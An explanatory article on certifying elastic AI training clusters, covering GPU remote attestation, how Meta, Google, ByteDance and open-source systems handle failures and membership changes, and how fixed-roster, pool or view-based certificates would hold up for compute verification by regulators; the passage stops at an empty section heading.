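# Attesting elastic training runs: how to certify a cluster whose machines keep changing

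## What does it mean to attest a training cluster?

Remote attestation is a procedure for proving to a distant party which device a computer is and what software it has loaded. Engineers developed it for machines such as cloud servers, hospital equipment and household gadgets. Researchers have since proposed using it to check claims about the large clusters of chips on which companies train AI models.

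Suppose a regulator holds a certificate that lists 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic of training. It certifies that they all run approved firmware and belong to one training run. Then a server with eight accelerators, a common number, fails, and the operator (the organisation that runs the cluster) replaces it with a standby server that holds eight others. The certificate's signatures are all still valid, but it now lists eight accelerators that are not in the run and omits eight that are. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates one failure every 18 minutes at that size. A possible remedy is to certify each successive membership of the cluster, together with the stretch of training for which it held.

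### The attestation exchange

Attestation relies on hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, so comparing two hashes is enough to tell whether the files are identical. A digital signature is a number that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if the message has changed by even one bit or if the signature was made with a different key.

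*Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) describes the simplest form of the exchange as a challenge and a response. The checking party sends a random number, and the device returns a proof of its own state that incorporates the number. The version for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, described in *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), has more parts and runs roughly as follows.

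1. Each GPU leaves the factory with a secret identity key inside it. When the GPU boots, it derives a further key pair, the attestation key, from measurements of its boot hardware, and signs the public half with the identity key.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
3. The GPU compiles a report of its measurements, which are in essence hashes of the firmware and settings it has loaded. It adds the nonce and signs the whole with the attestation key. This signed report is the evidence.
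4. The verifier follows the certificate chain, in which each key vouches for the next, from the manufacturer down to the attestation key. It also asks an online service whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate along the way.
5. With the attestation key now established as genuine, the verifier checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The report identifies the GPU's driver and start-up firmware. For those versions the verifier fetches the manufacturer's published reference values, often called "golden measurements".
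7. The verifier compares the report with the reference values, entry by entry. If everything matches, it takes the GPU to be in an expected state, and that is the verdict.

The server's main processor goes through a similar exchange. On the systems in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party checks both the GPU's report and a signed statement from the processor, which covers the virtual machine.

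*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet engineers' reference document on attestation, separates the verifier, which appraises evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result. A regulator could fill both roles, or it could leave the appraisal to NVIDIA, whose cloud service receives evidence and returns a signed result, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*. The regulator would then be trusting one company to vouch for the device, publish the reference values and judge whether the device meets them. A regulator in the manufacturer's own country might tolerate this. A treaty body with rival states as members would probably want to do the appraisal itself, but it would still have to trust the manufacturer's keys.

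The nonce is meant to ensure freshness. Without it, malware could record a device's good answer before altering the software and replay that answer whenever somebody asked, an attack Banks and colleagues describe. A recorded answer contains the wrong nonce, so the replay fails. But the nonce provides a fairly weak guarantee. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, it shows that the device signed the evidence after the verifier chose the number, but the measurements inside may be much older, such as values the device stored at boot.

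They list two alternatives to nonces. A device with a trustworthy clock can sign a timestamp, although many protected environments have no such clock. Or a central service can broadcast an identifier at intervals, and every device includes the latest one in its evidence. The broadcast looks attractive for a large cluster because the verifier doesn't have to track 100,000 separate nonces.

### What a verdict covers

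NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields of a verdict on a single GPU, including a device identifier, the hardware model, the driver and firmware versions, whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched, and whether secure boot (which lets a chip start only with approved system software) was on. The verdict establishes the GPU's identity and software state at about the time of the exchange.

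An attestation does not cover what happens afterwards. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a device's state might change immediately after it generates the evidence, and that a verifier can only shorten this window to a length it is willing to accept. Because a training run lasts for weeks or months, an attestation from the first minute is weak evidence about the cluster's state at the end.

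A match on firmware and driver also doesn't identify the program that the GPU then executes. Schambach and colleagues go beyond the standard exchange by adding a component to the operating system that hashes the running machine-learning application. Their system withholds decryption keys until that hash satisfies a policy. They benchmarked it on inference (the use of a finished model) with a single GPU, so its behaviour in a large training job is still an open question.

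*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) observes that GPU attestation establishes a device's identity but not the machine's physical location.

For a cluster, the most important gap is that NVIDIA's list has no field for the other servers in a job. It does have an optional field for a GPU's links to NVSwitches, the switch chips that join GPUs at close range. A regulator could collect 100,000 flawless verdicts and still not know whether the GPUs worked on one model, on fifty, or on none. Attesting a cluster therefore means claiming, beyond the individual verdicts, that these devices and no others worked together.

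Birkholz and colleagues describe one precedent, which they call a composite device. Their example is a large network router whose chassis has several slots, each producing its own evidence. A main slot collects this evidence, adds evidence about the router's layout, and sends it all to the verifier. A training cluster could in principle work the same way, with some service acting as the main slot. The verifier would then have to trust whatever describes the cluster's layout, and that layout keeps changing.

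### How the machines share the work

Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model. In each training step the machines run the model on a batch of data and compute a gradient, which tells how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. They then change the weights accordingly. One GPU can neither hold a very large model nor get through the data in reasonable time, so engineers split the job. *FailBench* (2026), a test harness for failures in distributed training, names three dominant methods, which engineers often combine:

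- **Data parallelism:** several groups of GPUs each hold a full copy of the model and work on different shares of the data.
- **Tensor parallelism:** several GPUs divide the arithmetic inside a single layer of the model.
- **Pipeline parallelism:** different GPUs hold different layers and pass intermediate results down the line.

A replica is a group of GPUs that together hold one full copy of the model. Inside a replica the GPUs typically use tensor and pipeline parallelism; between replicas they use data parallelism. *SPARe* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for N replicas of M GPUs each. In every step, replica i computes a gradient gᵢ from its own share of the data. The replicas then need the average,

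ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N,

and they obtain it by an all-reduce, an operation in which every participant contributes a value and every participant receives the combined result. No GPU has to talk to all the others for this. The GPU in position m of one replica exchanges data only with the GPUs in position m of the other replicas, so there are M separate exchanges with N members each. The optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into changes of weights, then updates every copy of the model. This is the optimizer step. Because all the replicas began the step with the same weights and applied the same average, they also end it with the same weights.

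The system periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains everything it needs to resume training: the weights, the optimizer's internal state and the position in the training data. Salpekar and colleagues' system, for example, has 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs. A step takes about 20 seconds, and the system usually saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or a little over half an hour.

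In plain data parallelism, the average requires all N gradients, so losing a single replica halts the entire job, as *SPARe* notes. Training software therefore has to track which replicas are taking part at every step, even without attestation. The average ḡ doesn't show which GPUs supplied the gradients, or whether there were 16 replicas or 17, so an unlisted replica could influence every weight in the model without being detectable from the average. Establishing afterwards which replicas took part requires a record made during training.

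### Why an outsider would want to know

The outside verifier in proposals of this kind is a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same. They say a verifier must confirm both that declared uses of large-scale computing are what the operator claims and that there are no undeclared uses.

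Cluster membership matters for checking both how much computation a training run used and how the model was produced. A rule might cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An estimate of that number depends on how many chips worked and for how long, so it will be too low if the membership list omits machines. Baker and colleagues consider, among other mechanisms, certificates signed by the chips stating that a given model came from particular code and data, though they doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. Such a certificate would be of limited value if other chips that signed nothing had also contributed to the training.

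To address undeclared uses, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an approach it calls compute accounting. A large training run and a harmless workload consist of the same basic arithmetic, so it is hard to recognise a violation by looking at a chip. The operator instead accounts for enough of its chip time to argue that the unverified remainder is too small for a violation. The paper also mentions limiting the connections between groups of chips, which would make it infeasible for those chips to join a larger run.

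When a machine leaves a declared run, its time becomes unexplained again. Salpekar and colleagues tested their system on about 98,000 GPUs. Split into 10 to 20 replicas, that would be roughly 4,900 to 9,800 GPUs each, so if one replica left the job for ten minutes, the operator would have some 800 to 1,600 GPU-hours to explain. The machines most likely spent that time restarting, but a fixed certificate would count them as busy with the declared run throughout, and would do so again at the next failure.

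Attestation can also expose information that an operator wants to keep private. The evidence can reveal to an attacker which devices run weak firmware, a risk that Birkholz and colleagues raise for attestation in general, and a running inventory of a company's largest cluster would interest its competitors. An operator may reasonably ask for a record that proves membership without publishing the full inventory.

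### Rosters and views

A roster is the list of device identities in the job at one time. It has to list devices rather than positions because a standby GPU that replaces a failed one takes the same position in the same replica, so a list of positions would not change.

A membership view, or view, is a roster together with the range of training steps for which it holds. View k is written as a pair (Rₖ, [aₖ, bₖ]), where Rₖ is the roster and aₖ and bₖ are the first and last steps. A view change is the transition from one view to the next for any reason, such as a failure, a removal by the operator, a new machine joining or a deliberate change of size.

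Suppose the server in the regulator's case fails 40 minutes into the run, during step 121 at 20 seconds a step. The first view then covers steps 1 to 120. The second view's roster differs in eight entries, and in the simplest case the view begins at step 121. But if the operator has to go back to the checkpoint from step 100, the run performs steps 101 to 120 twice, under different rosters, and only the second pass contributes to the finished model. A record of views must be able to include both passes and identify the one that contributed.

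Some writers on distributed systems call a view an "epoch". This can be confusing because in machine learning an epoch is one pass over the training data, and Birkholz and colleagues use the word for the time when a device produced its evidence.

Two other constructions, hash chains and Merkle trees, make long records of this kind manageable. In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. Anyone who holds the latest hash can detect a change to any earlier record, because the change would alter every later hash. A Merkle tree hashes the entries of a list in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on, until a single hash, the root, represents the entire list. To prove that one device belongs to a roster of 100,000, an operator reveals that device's entry and 17 hashes, and the rest of the roster can stay private.

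## How do elastic training systems change their membership?

Elastic training continues while the set of machines changes. Most large training systems are not elastic. When one GPU fails, every GPU restarts from the last checkpoint, as Salpekar and colleagues explain. The usual communication libraries are not elastic either, because they require the full list of members at start-up and cannot change it later.

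Five kinds of change are worth keeping apart, because they differ in how much warning the software gets and in whether the roster changes at all:

- **Crash:** a machine or a program on it stops working without notice.
- **Eviction:** the operator or its software removes a machine, whether or not the machine has failed.
- **Replacement:** another machine takes the position of one that has left.
- **Planned resize:** the operator adds or withdraws machines and announces this to the training software in advance.
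- **Software update:** the machines stay, but the program they run changes.

One incident can combine several of these changes. After a crash, an operator may evict the faulty machine, bring in a standby and install a pending update, all in the same restart.

### A crash in Meta's system

Salpekar and colleagues at Meta built FT-HSDP (fault-tolerant hybrid-shared data parallelism), which treats the replica as the unit of failure. When one GPU fails, the thousands of others in its replica also stop, while the remaining replicas keep training. Each GPU has a rank, its position in the replica, and the GPU with rank 0 acts as the replica's leader.

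1. The other GPUs wait for data that doesn't arrive. After 60 seconds the software treats the silent GPU as failed. At 20 seconds a step, the wait alone costs three steps.
2. In each surviving replica, the leader checks whether every GPU has finished exchanging gradients for the current training step. If all of them have, the replica applies the gradients and moves on. If even one has not, the whole replica discards its gradients and repeats the training step.
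3. The leaders report to a consensus service which training step they will do next. A consensus service is a small database, spread over several machines, that gives all its users the same answer. The replicas with the highest number count as healthy.
4. The main processors (CPUs) of the healthy replicas drop their connections to the missing replica and set up new ones among themselves. Training continues with one replica fewer.
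5. Meanwhile, the system finds replacement hardware, reboots every GPU in the failed replica and rebuilds the connections inside it. This takes about ten minutes.
6. The rebuilt replica copies the current weights and optimizer state from a healthy one and rejoins.

The check inside each replica resembles two-phase commit, a database procedure in which a coordinator collects a vote from every participant before any of them makes a change permanent. A crash can interrupt the gradient exchange halfway, leaving some GPUs in a replica with the complete sum and others without it. If each GPU then updated its weights with what it had, the replica would hold weights with two different update histories. The check happens before the optimizer changes any weights, so a replica that has to repeat the step has no changes to undo.

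Each replica makes this decision on its own, and the decisions can differ. In an example from the paper, replica 0 fails during step 99. Replica 1 has everything it needs and proceeds to step 100, while replicas 2 and 3 have to repeat step 99. When the replicas compare step numbers, replicas 2 and 3 are behind, so they copy their state from replica 1 even though their own hardware has not failed. The replicas that ran during a step can therefore differ from the replicas whose work survives in the model.

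### Catching up with a zero gradient

A returning replica needs a copy of the current weights, but the other replicas train another step while it is copying them, so the copy is out of date by the time it arrives. In most replicated systems, the others would have to slow down or stop until the returning replica had caught up.

FT-HSDP avoids this with a property of the gradient sum. Suppose replicas 0, 1 and 2 are about to train step 100, and replica 3 comes back with its counter at step 96. Replica 3 fetches the weights and optimizer state as they stood at the end of step 99. The others train step 100 in the meantime. When all four exchange gradients, replica 3 contributes a zero for every weight, so the sum is

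g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + 0 = g₀ + g₁ + g₂.

Replica 3 does no training in step 100 and adds nothing to the model, but it takes part in the exchange and receives the result, so it ends the step with the same model as the others. From step 101 it does its share of the training. A record that counts participants in the exchange would credit replica 3 with work it didn't do.

The copying has to finish within about 20 seconds, or the healthy GPUs will have to wait. They write their state to CPU memory, and the returning GPUs fetch it from there over an ordinary web protocol, which leaves the fast network between GPUs free for training. If the returning replica arrives late in a step, the software can make the others wait or let it join one step later. The engineers chose to have the others wait, up to a time limit. The exact step at which a member joins therefore depends on timing and can't be predicted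 from a schedule.

FT-HSDP handles the training data separately because Meta's machine-learning staff require that the run never skip or repeat a batch. At every step, it saves every GPU's position in the data to one small file, and a returning replica resumes its own share where it stopped.

### Where the list of members lives

The query for healthy replicas runs at the start of every step, so it has to be fast. Before the GPUs arrived, Salpekar and colleagues tested it by using CPUs to imitate a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. An early version took 9 seconds, nearly half a step. They reduced this to 700 milliseconds, and the delay was later the same on the real cluster.

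*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, describes a more centralised version of the same fault-tolerant gradient exchange. In what the paper calls the shrink phase, a global coordinator detects the fault, identifies the affected replica and directs the others to continue as a smaller group. The grow phase follows once operators have replaced the faulty machines: a new group of about 4,000 GPUs forms, and the coordinator adds it to the run.

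The two accounts differ on whether the replicas work out the membership by comparing step numbers or receive it from a coordinator. In both, a service outside the GPUs handles the current membership, so that service is the natural place to start for a record of views. But it handles membership by replica, so compiling a roster would also require knowing which devices made up each replica at the time.

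### The test on 98,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues compared their design with a full restart, which takes up to ten minutes at this scale. In their measurements, a job that returns all its GPUs to the company's internal cloud and requests a new set may wait five minutes, though keeping a few standbys shortens this considerably. Opening the network connections takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart takes several minutes because the software has to compile code and load its first batches. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute stall leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

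The engineers tested FT-HSDP by running 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each in four data-centre buildings and killing one replica. The others took about three minutes to detect the failure, deal with it and repeat the interrupted step, roughly twice as long as the engineers had expected. They traced 45 seconds of the excess to equipment that smooths out sudden changes in power draw and another 45 to a bug. They say they have solutions for both but had not yet repeated the test.

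From this they calculate an effective training time of 80%. In every 18 minutes the cluster stalls for 3, runs with 11 of its 12 replicas for 7, and runs at full strength for 8:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%.

(The paper prints the fraction as 11/18, which would give 68%, so this is evidently a slip.) The calculation seems generous because it leaves out a further stall of about 100 seconds. The step after the replica came back took about two minutes instead of 20 seconds. Subtracting that stall from the 8 good minutes would lower the result to about 71%.

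Both the 44% and the 80% depend on the estimate of 18 minutes between failures. On an earlier job with about 32,000 GPUs, the same engineers counted 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, assuming eight GPUs per server. Full restarts would then allow 80% effective training time, and FT-HSDP about 93% by the paper's method, so the advantage of FT-HSDP would shrink from 36 percentage points to about 13. Salpekar and colleagues don't say why the larger cluster should fail so much more often than the earlier rate implies.

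Dropping replicas also changes how much data goes into each step, which might harm the model. The full-size test was too short to settle this, so the team trained smaller models on 256 GPUs and removed up to three replicas at a time, in some cases for 4,000 steps. Progress fluctuated but ended up indistinguishable from that of an undisturbed run. The team concedes that extrapolating from 256 GPUs to 100,000 is questionable. They also recommend multiplying the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, by the square root of the fraction of replicas that are healthy. With 11 of 12 replicas healthy, the factor is √(11/12), or about 0.96. Anyone reproducing a run that follows this advice would need to know the number of healthy replicas at every step.

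### A membership list in torchft

Meta's system is internal, but a related design is available in torchft, a library for PyTorch, the framework used for much of today's training code. PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* describes a single server for the whole job, called the Lighthouse, and a Manager for each replica. Replicas send the Lighthouse short messages called heartbeats at regular intervals, and it treats a replica as healthy as long as its heartbeats keep arriving. At each step, the Managers request the current quorum, the set of replicas that will train together. The same mechanism is supposed to stop a divided network from training as two separate jobs.

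Every training step is a transaction. At the end of the step, each GPU in the replica reports whether its part succeeded, and if any reports an error, they all discard the gradients. A restarted replica copies its weights from a healthy one, as in FT-HSDP, so a job can continue without checkpoints as long as one replica survives.

The quorum is the nearest thing in these systems to a membership view. PyTorch's *Coordination (Low Level API)* lists its fields, with a warning that they may still change:

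| Part | Field | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum | quorum_id | the number of the current quorum |
| | participants | the list of members |
| | created | when the server formed the quorum |
| Each member | replica_id | the replica's name, a string of text |
| | address, store_address | network addresses of the replica and its data store |
| | step | the training step the replica has reached |
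| | world_size | how many workers the replica contains |
| | shrink_only | whether the quorum may only get smaller |
| | timeout | how long to wait for a quorum |
| | data | any further data the replica supplies |

This provides a number, a list of members and a step for each member, which is a fair part of what a view needs. But the members are replicas, and the operator's software assigns their names. The fields include no device identity, hardware key or signature, and nothing links one quorum to the previous one. If a replica came back under its old name with ten different GPUs, the list might look the same except perhaps for an address. An operator could put device identities into the free data field, but an outsider would have to trust the operator to report them correctly.

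PyTorch and the cloud company Crusoe tested the library on 300 GPUs in 30 servers, with each server as one replica and a small model of one billion weights. In the first run, which lasted a little over 19 hours, a script deliberately cancelled a replica every 60 seconds. The job attempted 6,249 steps and committed 5,145 of them, or 82%. It discarded 1,104 steps, close to the 1,100 injected failures, so a failure typically lost the job one step. One server also turned out to be faulty during the run, and the team shrank the job to 25 servers until they had replaced it.

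In the second run, failures came at random intervals of 0 to 30 seconds, averaging 15. Between 1 and 30 servers took part in each step, with an average of 18.9. The job committed only 268 of its first 888 steps. The average step took 15.5 seconds, so the membership changed about once per step. PyTorch calls this rate extreme and says real jobs usually run for tens of minutes or hours between failures. The model still kept improving, which suggests that training itself sets no practical minimum on how long a view must last.

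In a third run, the replicas trained separately and exchanged results only once every 40 steps. This raised throughput on the cluster's slow network from about 1,200 to 4,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second. But if a replica disappears 30 steps after an exchange and misses the next one, none of its work from those 30 steps enters the shared model. For this type of training, membership therefore seems better defined per exchange than per step.

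### Fewer slices at Google

Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models on TPUs, its own accelerator chips, using several pods of 8,960 chips each in more than one data centre. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. When one occurs, the system continues with fewer "slices", which are groups of chips within the job. This change takes tens of seconds, whereas waiting for healthy machines used to take ten minutes or more. While the failed slice recovers, the run keeps about 97% of its throughput. If throughput falls in proportion to the missing chips, a slice is about 3% of the job, compared with about 8% for one of the 12 replicas in Meta's test. Google discloses little else about how the change works, as Salpekar and colleagues also note.

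The Gemini run also evicted chips that had not crashed. Some faulty chips produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. When a step looked suspicious, the system immediately repeated it and compared checksums from each device. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a hardware fault. The system usually removed chips within minutes after they began producing such errors.

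A single Python program coordinates all the accelerators, has a view of the entire system, and carries out every change of membership. A record drawn from that program would therefore be only as trustworthy as the program itself. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. Google attributes about half of the remaining time to elastic changes and half to rare cases in which elasticity failed, so even a system built for such changes sometimes needs a slower fallback.

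### Evicting machines on suspicion

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, takes eviction much further. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that managed a three-month training job on 9,600 GPUs and kept it productive up to 97% of the time. ByteRobust is designed to isolate a fault quickly and find the cause later.

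The hardest case is a job that hangs without an error message. ByteRobust then collects a stack trace, which lists the functions being executed, from every training process. Healthy machines mostly show the same trace, so ByteRobust groups the traces and treats the small groups as suspect. It then looks for a set of machines that includes all the suspect ones, such as a pipeline, and evicts the entire set.

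Most of the machines it removes in this way are healthy. In a 9,600-GPU job, a pipeline occupies 8 machines, of which typically only 1 or 2 are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept the 6 or 7 false positives because an exact diagnosis would leave thousands of GPUs idle. In one incident the system evicted 6 machines, and several days of stress testing found defective cores in 2 of them. All 6 were busy outside the training run during those days. An auditor therefore can't infer from an eviction that a machine is faulty or idle.

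Replacements come from a pool of warm standbys. ByteDance estimates a machine's daily failure rate from past data and treats failures as independent, so the number of machines that fail together follows a binomial distribution. It keeps enough standbys to cover 99% of cases, which is only 4 for a job with 1,024 machines. Wan and colleagues calculate that recovery with standbys is about 11 times faster than restarting and requeuing the whole job. *PHOENIX* (2026) also swaps reserved spare machines into a running job, using in-memory checkpoints so that the other machines avoid a full restart.

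A ByteDance standby machine has already passed its self-checks and installed the job's software. Its processes start, run up to a barrier in the code and then sleep, periodically checking with the controller for a signal to join. This complicates attestation because a standby may well have the same firmware, driver and training program as a working member. If so, a measurement of its software could not tell the two apart, since they differ only in whether the controller has signaled them to join.

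A training system can recover from some failures without changing its membership. Across 19 large ByteDance jobs, evicting a machine after a real-time check resolved 33% of failures. Restarting the job on the same machines resolved another 23%, and restoring an earlier version of the code resolved 9%.

### New code on the same machines

Changes to code or data accounted for 17% of the interruptions ByteDance recorded over three months and 778,135 training jobs. Engineers keep improving the program while a job runs. To apply an update, ByteRobust stops the training processes, changes the code in place and restarts on the same machines. With about 16,000 GPUs, this took 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds for sending the job back through the scheduler.

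Wan and colleagues count 20 updates of this sort and 12 returns to an older version during the three-month job. A one-month job with a different type of model had 31 updates and 14 returns. None of these 77 events required a new machine, so a record of rosters alone could omit all of them, even though each changed the program producing the model.

Two practices at ByteDance make the sequence harder to follow. Engineers install urgent fixes at once but hold less urgent changes until the next failure, for at most 24 hours by default. New code and new machines therefore often arrive in the same restart. After an update, engineers also sometimes roll the run back several steps to check that the new code reproduces the old results bit for bit, so the run performs those steps twice, under different software.

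### Moving the model between live machines

Removing an entire replica when one GPU is lost wastes the replica's working GPUs. The system can instead keep the surviving machines and divide the missing machine's work among them. This requires resharding, which means redistributing the data, the weights or the optimizer state across the new set of machines.

*ElasWave* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 96 Huawei accelerators in 12 servers. With the largest model, each of three replicas occupied 32 accelerators. When a server with 8 accelerators fails, a system that drops whole replicas loses all 32, including 24 healthy ones. ElasWave loses only the 8, and its throughput in this case was 60% higher than torchft's. It does this by moving four things.

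- **Training examples:** the surviving replicas take over the failed machine's share. If three machines each handled 2 examples at a time, the remaining two handle 3 each, and the total stays at 6.
- **Model layers:** the pipeline stage that lost a machine is now slower than the rest, so the system moves some of its layers to other stages. While the copy is under way, the old machine keeps computing gradients for the layer and sends them on to the new one.
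- **Optimizer state:** each machine holds only one piece of this, so a crash could destroy the only copy. ElasWave therefore has every machine keep a copy of its neighbour's piece in CPU memory and update it at every step, which costs less than 1% of throughput.
- **Random-number state:** many models switch off random parts of themselves during training. The system moves the state of the random-number generator along with the examples and layers, so that they see the same random numbers as in an undisturbed run.

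ElasWave also edits the communication groups in place and leaves intact links alone. In groups of 8 to 64 accelerators this took 0.15 to 0.37 seconds, while rebuilding all the connections took 12 to 16 seconds. These are small groups, and results at 96 accelerators may not carry over to 100,000.

After such a change, the machines of one replica are doing part of another's work, and a layer may be on a different machine than before. The roster still lists the machines in the job, but it no longer shows what each one does. The layout can even change while the roster stays the same. Between optimizer steps, *COPUS* (2026) changes how a model is divided among GPUs to suit the batch size. It moves the weights and optimizer state to CPU memory, rebuilds the communication groups and loads everything back in the new arrangement.

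*LiveR* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) handles planned resizes by preparing the next configuration in the background while the current one keeps training. It is designed for cheap cloud machines that the provider can reclaim, often with about two minutes' notice. Each configuration gets a number that only goes up, called a generation, and at most two generations exist at once. Newly added GPUs load the model code and run a rehearsal in which the software intercepts every communication with other machines and returns immediately, so they can warm up without delaying the rest of the cluster.

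When the new generation is ready, the old one finishes its current step and pauses. The software has already calculated where each part of each layer must go. The weights then move directly from GPU to GPU, one layer at a time, through a buffer that is typically 512 megabytes to 1 gigabyte. If a layer was split evenly across 4 GPUs and will now be split across 8, each old GPU supplies two of the new portions. All machines then switch to the new communication groups, which takes under half a second, and the next step begins with the new members.

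On 32 GPUs, the pause lasted 2 to 6 seconds, 14 to 23 times shorter than a restart from a checkpoint. In a 24-hour test with 47 resizes, the pauses totaled 7 minutes, compared with more than 130 minutes for restarts. Liu and colleagues report transferring about 28 gigabytes for a model with 14 billion weights. The weights alone occupy that much at two bytes each, so the figure appears to leave out the optimizer state, which is usually larger. To check the result, they changed the layout of a smaller model mid-run and found that it matched an undisturbed copy exactly.

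LiveR always changes membership between two complete steps, so its views have unusually clean boundaries. But the GPUs for the next view are powered up and running the model's code some time before the switch, and they may never join. If a machine crashes before the transfer is complete, LiveR abandons the handover and restarts from the latest checkpoint. The event to record is therefore the switch, because a resize announcement is poor evidence that the membership changed.

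## Can a certificate for a fixed set of machines survive this?

A certificate for a training run could name any of five things:

- **A fixed roster:** the devices in the job when it starts.
- **A fixed pool:** those devices plus the standbys, with a single attestation of each at the start.
- **An admission policy:** the rule that a machine must satisfy to join, without a list of the machines that did.
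- **A sequence of views:** each successive roster, with the training steps for which it held.
- **The participants of every step:** a separate list for each training step, even if nothing has changed.

They differ in how soon they go out of date and in which of the operator's claims they can support.

### How long a roster lasts

If failures arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the waiting time until the next one follows an exponential distribution. With an average of T minutes between failures, a roster survives for t minutes with probability

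P = e^(−t/T).

Meta estimates one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. At that rate, the chance that the roster lasts an hour is e^(−60/18), or about 3.6%. It has an even chance of lasting 12.5 minutes and about a 16% chance of lasting until the first routine checkpoint, after 100 steps of 20 seconds each.

These figures may be too pessimistic. At one failure per 50 minutes, the rate that Meta's 32,000-GPU job implies, a roster would last an hour 30% of the time. Failures also aren't fully independent: on the smaller job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. When the same servers fail repeatedly, failures bunch together and leave longer quiet periods, so a roster would last an hour somewhat more often than the formula predicts. Neither correction helps much over a run of several weeks, because even at one failure per 50 minutes, the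 formula gives a roster less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of lasting a single day.

A fixed roster works best for small jobs. At the per-GPU interruption rate of the 32,000-GPU job, 1,000 GPUs in 125 servers would have a 75% chance of running for a day without interruption, and 64 GPUs would have an 88% chance of running for a week. That may be good enough for a short fine-tuning job, which trains a finished model a little further.

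*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses enforcing a fixed roster in hardware. In its "fixed set", chips belong to a predefined pod and can exchange data quickly within it but only slowly with anything outside. The chips would test for unauthorized changes and stop working if, for example, somebody connected an additional chip. A routine repair could therefore look the same as tampering. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that any solution must allow failed units to be replaced and that this may be particularly hard for the fixed set. They leave open the question of how to update the list of permitted chips securely.

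### A chip list in the workload certificate

Baker and colleagues note that an operator could defeat their signed workload certificates by mixing in chips that lack the required system software. Those chips would exchange data with the compliant ones and log nothing. As one countermeasure, they propose that the cluster's master CPU keep a roster of its chips and include their identities in the certificate, so that unauthorized additions or omissions could become apparent. Alternatively, the chips could check one another, each presenting a certificate from the verifier that it runs the required software.

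The proposal is part of a footnote, and Baker and colleagues don't specify there what the master CPU should do when the list changes. It could do several things:

- **Keep the starting list.** Every legitimate replacement then looks like an unauthorized addition.
- **Report the list at the end of the run.** A machine that worked for weeks and then failed would be missing. An operator could also hide a machine by removing it just before the end.
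- **Accumulate every chip that ever took part.** No chip is missing, but the list doesn't show when any of them worked. With 80 failures a day and eight new GPUs each time, a 30-day run could add 19,200 entries to a list of 100,000, or fewer if repaired servers return.
- **Issue a new list at every change.** The certificate then becomes a sequence of views.

Only the last of these preserves the list's purpose of revealing additions and omissions, but it requires a source for the changes. Meta's system has no single master CPU, so whichever processor filled that role would have to get its list from the consensus service or observe the connections itself.

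### A pool with its standbys

If the operator lists the spare servers in advance, swapping one in no longer makes the certificate false. Suppose each failure takes one server out of service for three days of testing and repair. At 80 failures a day, 240 servers are out at any time, so the pool needs about 1,920 spare GPUs, or 2% of the cluster. A repaired server can return without any change to the list. But a chip that can't be repaired has to be replaced from outside the pool, so this certificate also goes out of date, though probably over weeks rather than minutes.

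A chip registry would be a much larger pool. It would track every advanced chip from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms and rates registries as achievable in the near term. It gives the same rating to limiting cluster size through external infrastructure, but rates networking limits inside the chips as speculative.

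That matters because a pool certificate is only useful if machines outside the pool can't contribute. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a few compromised devices could secretly pass averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. One listed server could bring in the work of thousands of unlisted ones this way. Rosters and views have the same loophole, since they too only list machines.

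A single attestation at the start also provides little evidence about what software runs later. ByteDance changed the program of one job 32 times in three months, and Meta's system reboots thousands of GPUs after each failure. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to show that firmware has been continuously present, such as a hardware counter that advances whenever a chip runs without properly signed firmware. The verifier could later read the counter to detect the lapse.

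The pool's other weakness is that it doesn't separate working machines from idle ones. If 98,000 GPUs are split into 16 replicas of 6,125 each (Meta uses 10 to 20 replicas), and each of 80 failures a day stops one replica for ten minutes, the run would lose about 82,000 GPU-hours a day. The 1,920 spares add about 46,000. Together they equal 5,300 GPUs working around the clock, or about 5% of the pool. The ten-minute rebuilding periods would be awkward to use for other work, but an operator could use the spares for it for days.

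### A rule instead of a list

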